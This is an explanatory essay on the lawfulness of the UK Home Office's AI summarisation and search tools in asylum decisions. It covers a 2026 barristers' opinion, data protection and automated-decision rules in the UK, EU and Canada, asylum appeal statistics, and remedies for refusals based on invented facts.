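In March 2026 the Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. It concludes that the Home Office is probably acting unlawfully in some respects. The group commissioned the opinion and campaigns against the tools, and the barristers had only public information. But they made several concessions to the Home Office, which suggests that they were not simply writing a campaign document.

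The barristers argue that both tools can change or leave out facts that a caseworker has a legal duty to consider, because they write new text instead of pointing to existing text. They accept that "no issue would arise" if the caseworker uses a summary but also properly considers all the source material. If she relies on the summary instead, she may decide the claim without considering relevant evidence, which is a ground for judicial review.

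She may also make a material error of fact. Since a 2004 Court of Appeal ruling, English judges have been able to set aside a decision for such an error, but normally only if the true fact is uncontentious, the claimant was not responsible for the mistake, and the mistake played a material part in the reasoning. An invented answer in an asylum summary could meet this test fairly easily, because the transcript shows what the claimant said. Pettifer would have more difficulty if her department had no recording.

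The duty to inquire applies to the department's choice of tool as well as to individual decisions. English law requires an authority to take reasonable steps to inform itself before it acts, a rule known as the *Tameside* duty after a 1976 case about schools. The barristers think that the duty is heightened here because a wrong refusal can return someone to persecution. In their view, the Home Office had to:

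- measure how often both tools are inaccurate
- test whether they make decisions worse
- look for bias
- consider alternatives
- continue monitoring after the rollout

They thought it had not done enough. The department has a better defence for the summary tool, because it counted rejected summaries in the pilot and sampled more after the rollout. For the search tool, the pilot measured only how confident users felt, and the department has since stopped testing. Judges usually let the authority decide how far to inquire unless its decision was unreasonable, so this part of the case could depend on whether they accept the stricter standard.

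The barristers argue that procedural fairness entitles claimants to know that the Home Office is using AI and how, and to receive the summaries. They compare the department's secrecy with earlier failures of disclosure, including a 2008 case about NICE, the body that assesses drugs for the health service. NICE had given a drug manufacturer a version of its economic model that the company could read but not run, and the Court of Appeal held that this was unfair. The comparison is helpful but not exact, because NICE's model was central to its decision, while the Home Office would say that a summary only helps a caseworker find her way around a transcript. A court would therefore want to know how caseworkers use the summaries in practice, and the department has published little evidence about that.

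The data protection argument may be the most practical. British law requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to see and correct it. A summary that attributes an invented statement to a claimant is inaccurate personal data, whoever signs the final decision. An exemption lets the Home Office restrict some of these rights when applying them would be likely to prejudice immigration control, but the barristers could not see how correcting a summary would do that. A claimant could ask for her summary today without going to court, but she has to know that it exists, and the authority normally has a month to reply.

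The barristers also considered the European Convention on Human Rights, whose ban on torture and inhuman treatment requires a rigorous assessment before a country sends anyone back to danger. They accept that a state may use AI in this assessment if a person makes the decision and there are adequate safeguards, including a robust appeals process. They think the government's AI Playbook as a whole is unlikely to bind the Home Office directly, although a court could use it to judge what is reasonable and fair. The Playbook says departments must make users aware of an AI system and of how to challenge its decisions.

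No court appears to have ruled on the Home Office's use of AI tools in asylum claims. The Open Rights Group said the legal opinion on the tools "opens the way to legal challenges" by asylum applicants, according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*. But applicants are unlikely to challenge a summary if they don't know it exists. The borders inspectorate has asked the group for more information while it plans next year's inspections, Bot Mutiny reports, but will not confirm which topics it is considering.

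### Reasons that a model wrote

If a model also writes the refusal letter, the letter becomes a less reliable guide to what went wrong. In *Lessons from Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the Australian judge Melissa Perry (2025) argues that a duty to give reasons requires officials to set out their own thinking, "warts and all", because courts and claimants search it for errors. If a model writes any part, asking whether the reasons contain an error becomes artificial, because the model's polished account may conceal the official's mistake or introduce one the official never made.

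Perry thinks this could mean the official has not fulfilled the duty to give reasons, even if she later testifies that she adopted the model's text. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the tribunal of the Robodebt years, bars its members from using generative AI for any part of their reasons.

A complete ban may be too strict for ordinary officials. Many already use standard paragraphs and colleagues' drafts. A caseworker who dictates her real reasons and has a model correct the grammar has not hidden anything. The problem arises when she types "refuse, can work part-time" and the model supplies the rest of the reasons. The department could keep her original notes with the letter and release both on appeal, so that the tribunal could see which reasons were hers.

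### Rights that depend on a machine deciding

The best-known European protection against automated decisions, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, would probably not help Pettifer because a senior official signed the refusal. The article restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such a decision, the person can usually ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

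The EU's Court of Justice has made that signature less decisive. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a credit score from a German agency. The agency argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that the score itself was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, because the agency would not count as having made a decision and the lender did not know how the score had been calculated.

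An AI recommendation to refuse a benefit could fall within this ruling if officials nearly always follow it. An AI summary is a harder case because it does not score the claimant or propose a result, and the official may have many other documents. The court's concern about a gap would still support a claimant whose refusal depended almost entirely on AI text, but she would need to prove how the official had used that text.

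In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the credit company claimed that the information contained trade secrets, it had to submit the disputed information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

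Nobody could explain in this way why a model chose a café rather than a bakery. A department could show Pettifer which recording the tool processed and the exact minute from which it produced the sentence. That would help her more than an account of how language models work.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further in one respect, because it covers decisions that people make on the basis of AI output. It entitles the person affected to a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Another provision requires authorities to tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them. But both provisions apply only to high-risk systems, so they would not cover most tools that transcribe or summarise. They will probably have little effect before December 2027.

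Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows significant decisions to be made without human involvement in more cases, provided that people can learn about them, respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or religion. The safeguards apply only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". A caseworker who reads a summary, thinks about it and refuses the claim is meaningfully involved, even if the summary is false. British courts may consider *SCHUFA* but do not have to follow it.

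Britain also has a public register of the algorithms that government bodies use, and central departments must record the tools they use in decision-making. The Home Office has registered a visa tool but neither of its asylum tools. According to Illingworth, the Home Office explained that their development began before the register became compulsory and that the entries "are being completed retrospectively". The courts service and the schools inspectorate have already registered their summarising tools. A claimant could not learn from an entry whether a caseworker had used the tool in her case, but if caseworkers use the tool in nearly every case, her lawyer could learn from the entry what to request.

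Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* comes closest to closing the gap. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so the department in Pettifer's case could not avoid it merely by pointing to the official's signature. Federal departments must assess each system's impact, and their duties become stricter as the impact rises. These duties include telling people beforehand that a system will be involved, explaining the decision afterwards and telling people how to challenge it. It is still debatable whether a tool that only transcribes a call "assists" a decision. The directive is also a government policy, so it gives Pettifer a weaker claim in court than a statute would.

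### What appeals correct

Most people refused asylum in Britain probably appeal. Percentages in the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) imply that the tribunal received about 11,700 asylum and related appeals between April and June 2026, a rate of about 47,000 a year. In the year to June, the Home Office refused 73,478 people, including family members, according to its *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* (2026). One appeal can cover a whole family, so the share who appeal is hard to calculate, but it is probably well over half. The Home Office could give a better figure, but when it answered Parliament about its data on appeals, the published data stopped at March 2023.

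| April to June 2026 | Immigration and asylum | Benefits and child support |
|---|---|---|
| New appeals | 22,000 | 46,000 |
| Appeals closed | 17,000 | 31,000 |
| Share of these that a judge or panel dealt with | 45% | 65% |
| Share of those that the person won | 39% (asylum only) | 60% |
| Average time to close an appeal | 72 weeks (asylum only) | 37 weeks |
| Appeals still open | 156,000 | 129,000 |

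Appeals correct many results. For asylum claims made between 2007 and 2022, the share granted was on average 20 percentage points higher after appeals and reconsiderations than at the first decision. Claimants of personal independence payment, a disability benefit, won 67% of the appeals that reached a hearing.

Appeal outcomes do not show how often AI misled an official. A tribunal hears the case afresh, often with new evidence, so it can reach the right answer without learning that an AI summary was false. If the decision letter does not mention the summary, the tribunal has no reason to check it.

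Many people also never get a tribunal decision. Across all immigration appeals, claimants or the Home Office withdrew 29%, the tribunal struck out 17% over unpaid fees, and 9% were late or otherwise invalid, which left 45% for the tribunal to decide. Suppose that 1,000 people are refused asylum on the basis of invented facts and 650 of them appeal. At that rate, the tribunal would rule on about 290 appeals, and about 115 people would win at the usual success rate. People who can prove a fabrication should do better than average, but even if all 290 won, about 700 refusals would stand, apart from any that the Home Office withdrew itself.

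The government plans to move most appeals from the tribunal to a new Independent Immigration Appeals Authority, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). The House of Commons sent the bill to the Lords on 18 November. A government spokesperson told LBC that ministers were replacing a "broken appeals system" to end unacceptable delays. The delays harm people with strong cases, who can wait more than a year to win.

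Critics doubt that the authority will be independent enough. It would sit within the Home Office (International Bar Association, *Immigration*), and Amnesty UK says the bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny of the department's decisions (EIN, *Amnesty UK warns Immigration and Asylum Bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny*). In October an MP, Siân Berry, tried to delete a provision that she said would stop individuals seeking judicial review of the authority's decisions (UK Parliament, *Immigration and Asylum Bill (Amendment Paper)*, 2026). However, the version sent to the Lords includes a right of appeal to the Upper Tribunal. If the reforms make appeals weaker as well as faster, the Home Office will find it harder to cite appeals as the safeguard that makes its AI tools lawful.

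### Remedies that do not rely on an appeal

The state could instead bear the burden of proof for facts that come only from its own records. Pettifer would still have to prove that she is disabled. But if she denied the café job, the department would have to produce the recording or other evidence, or stop relying on the claim that she had the job. This would mostly reverse the burden in Robodebt, where people had to search for old payslips to disprove debts calculated by a formula.

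The rule would sometimes help a dishonest claimant. She might admit by telephone that she has a job, then deny it when the recording turns out to be blank. The caseworker could still give evidence from memory, and the department could ask the employer. The department would still lose some sound cases, but it could lose fewer by keeping its recordings.

A department could also suspend debt collection while someone disputes the debt. If it waits 37 weeks to collect £2,000 that the person does owe, the delay costs about £70 in interest at 5% a year. Some people would dispute genuine debts to gain time, and some would spend the money, so the full cost would be higher. But a person who has to pay £2,000 she does not owe may fall behind on her rent. Pettifer has no debt to suspend. The department could make provisional payments to her instead, but she might have to repay nine months of them if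 she lost. Most people appealing against an asylum refusal can already remain in the country until the tribunal decides.

Neither remedy reaches people who don't know about the error. Once a department finds that a tool has invented a fact, it could notify everyone whose file went through the same version and send each of them the relevant AI text. A letter saying only that "an error may have affected your case" would alarm thousands of people and help few. The Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to take measures for affected applicants, though the group's summary does not specify them. The Home Office does not tell claimants about the tool, so it presumably has not notified the people whose cases were covered by the 30 summaries that failed a second review.

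Notices still depend on people opening and understanding a letter. The department could reopen the cases itself, starting with the refusals. Suppose a faulty version was in use for two weeks and handled 3,800 claims, of which the department refused 1,520. Checking the stated facts in each refusal against the sources might take half an hour, or 760 hours for all of them. If one refusal in 200 depended on an invented fact, the department would find seven or eight wrong refusals. Each would take about 100 hours of checking to find, which would cost about £4,000 at £40 an hour.

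The Open Rights Group opinion cites a report in *The Times* that an asylum appeal also costs about £4,000. The review would cost roughly as much as an appeal for each person it helped, and it would include people who would never have appealed. If only one refusal in 2,000 were wrong, the cost per person helped would be ten times as high. A department could first check a random sample to estimate how many refusals were wrong. Finding omissions would take much longer.

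Reopening cases on a large scale is possible. Britain's benefits department has reviewed hundreds of thousands of sickness benefit and pension files after discovering that it had underpaid people. Reopening a case is harder when other people have relied on the decision, because cancelling a licence or an award years later could harm someone who had nothing to do with the error. In those cases, compensation may be better than a new decision.

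### The cost of showing people the summary

Showing claimants the AI text before the decision would prevent some of these problems, but it would use up some of the time the tool saves. If sending the summary took five minutes and one claimant in five returned comments that took half an hour to consider, this would add an average of 11 minutes a case, nearly half of the 23 minutes saved in the Home Office's pilot. Claimants might argue over wording or add new claims, and lawyers would want payment for reading another document. Claimants who have no lawyer and do not read English would need a translation.

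Preventing a few appeals would pay for much of the work of letting claimants check the summary. The 23 minutes of caseworker time saved per case are worth about £15 at £40 an hour, so one unnecessary £4,000 appeal cancels the savings on about 260 cases. The check need not delay decisions much either, because the Home Office could send the summary with the interview record, which claimants can already correct, and they would check both while they waited.

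The barristers suggest that the Home Office could also use a tool that indexes the transcript instead of rewriting it. It might, for example, list paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 as mentioning torture. An index could point to the wrong paragraph or miss one, but the caseworker would have to read the claimant's own words to learn what she said.
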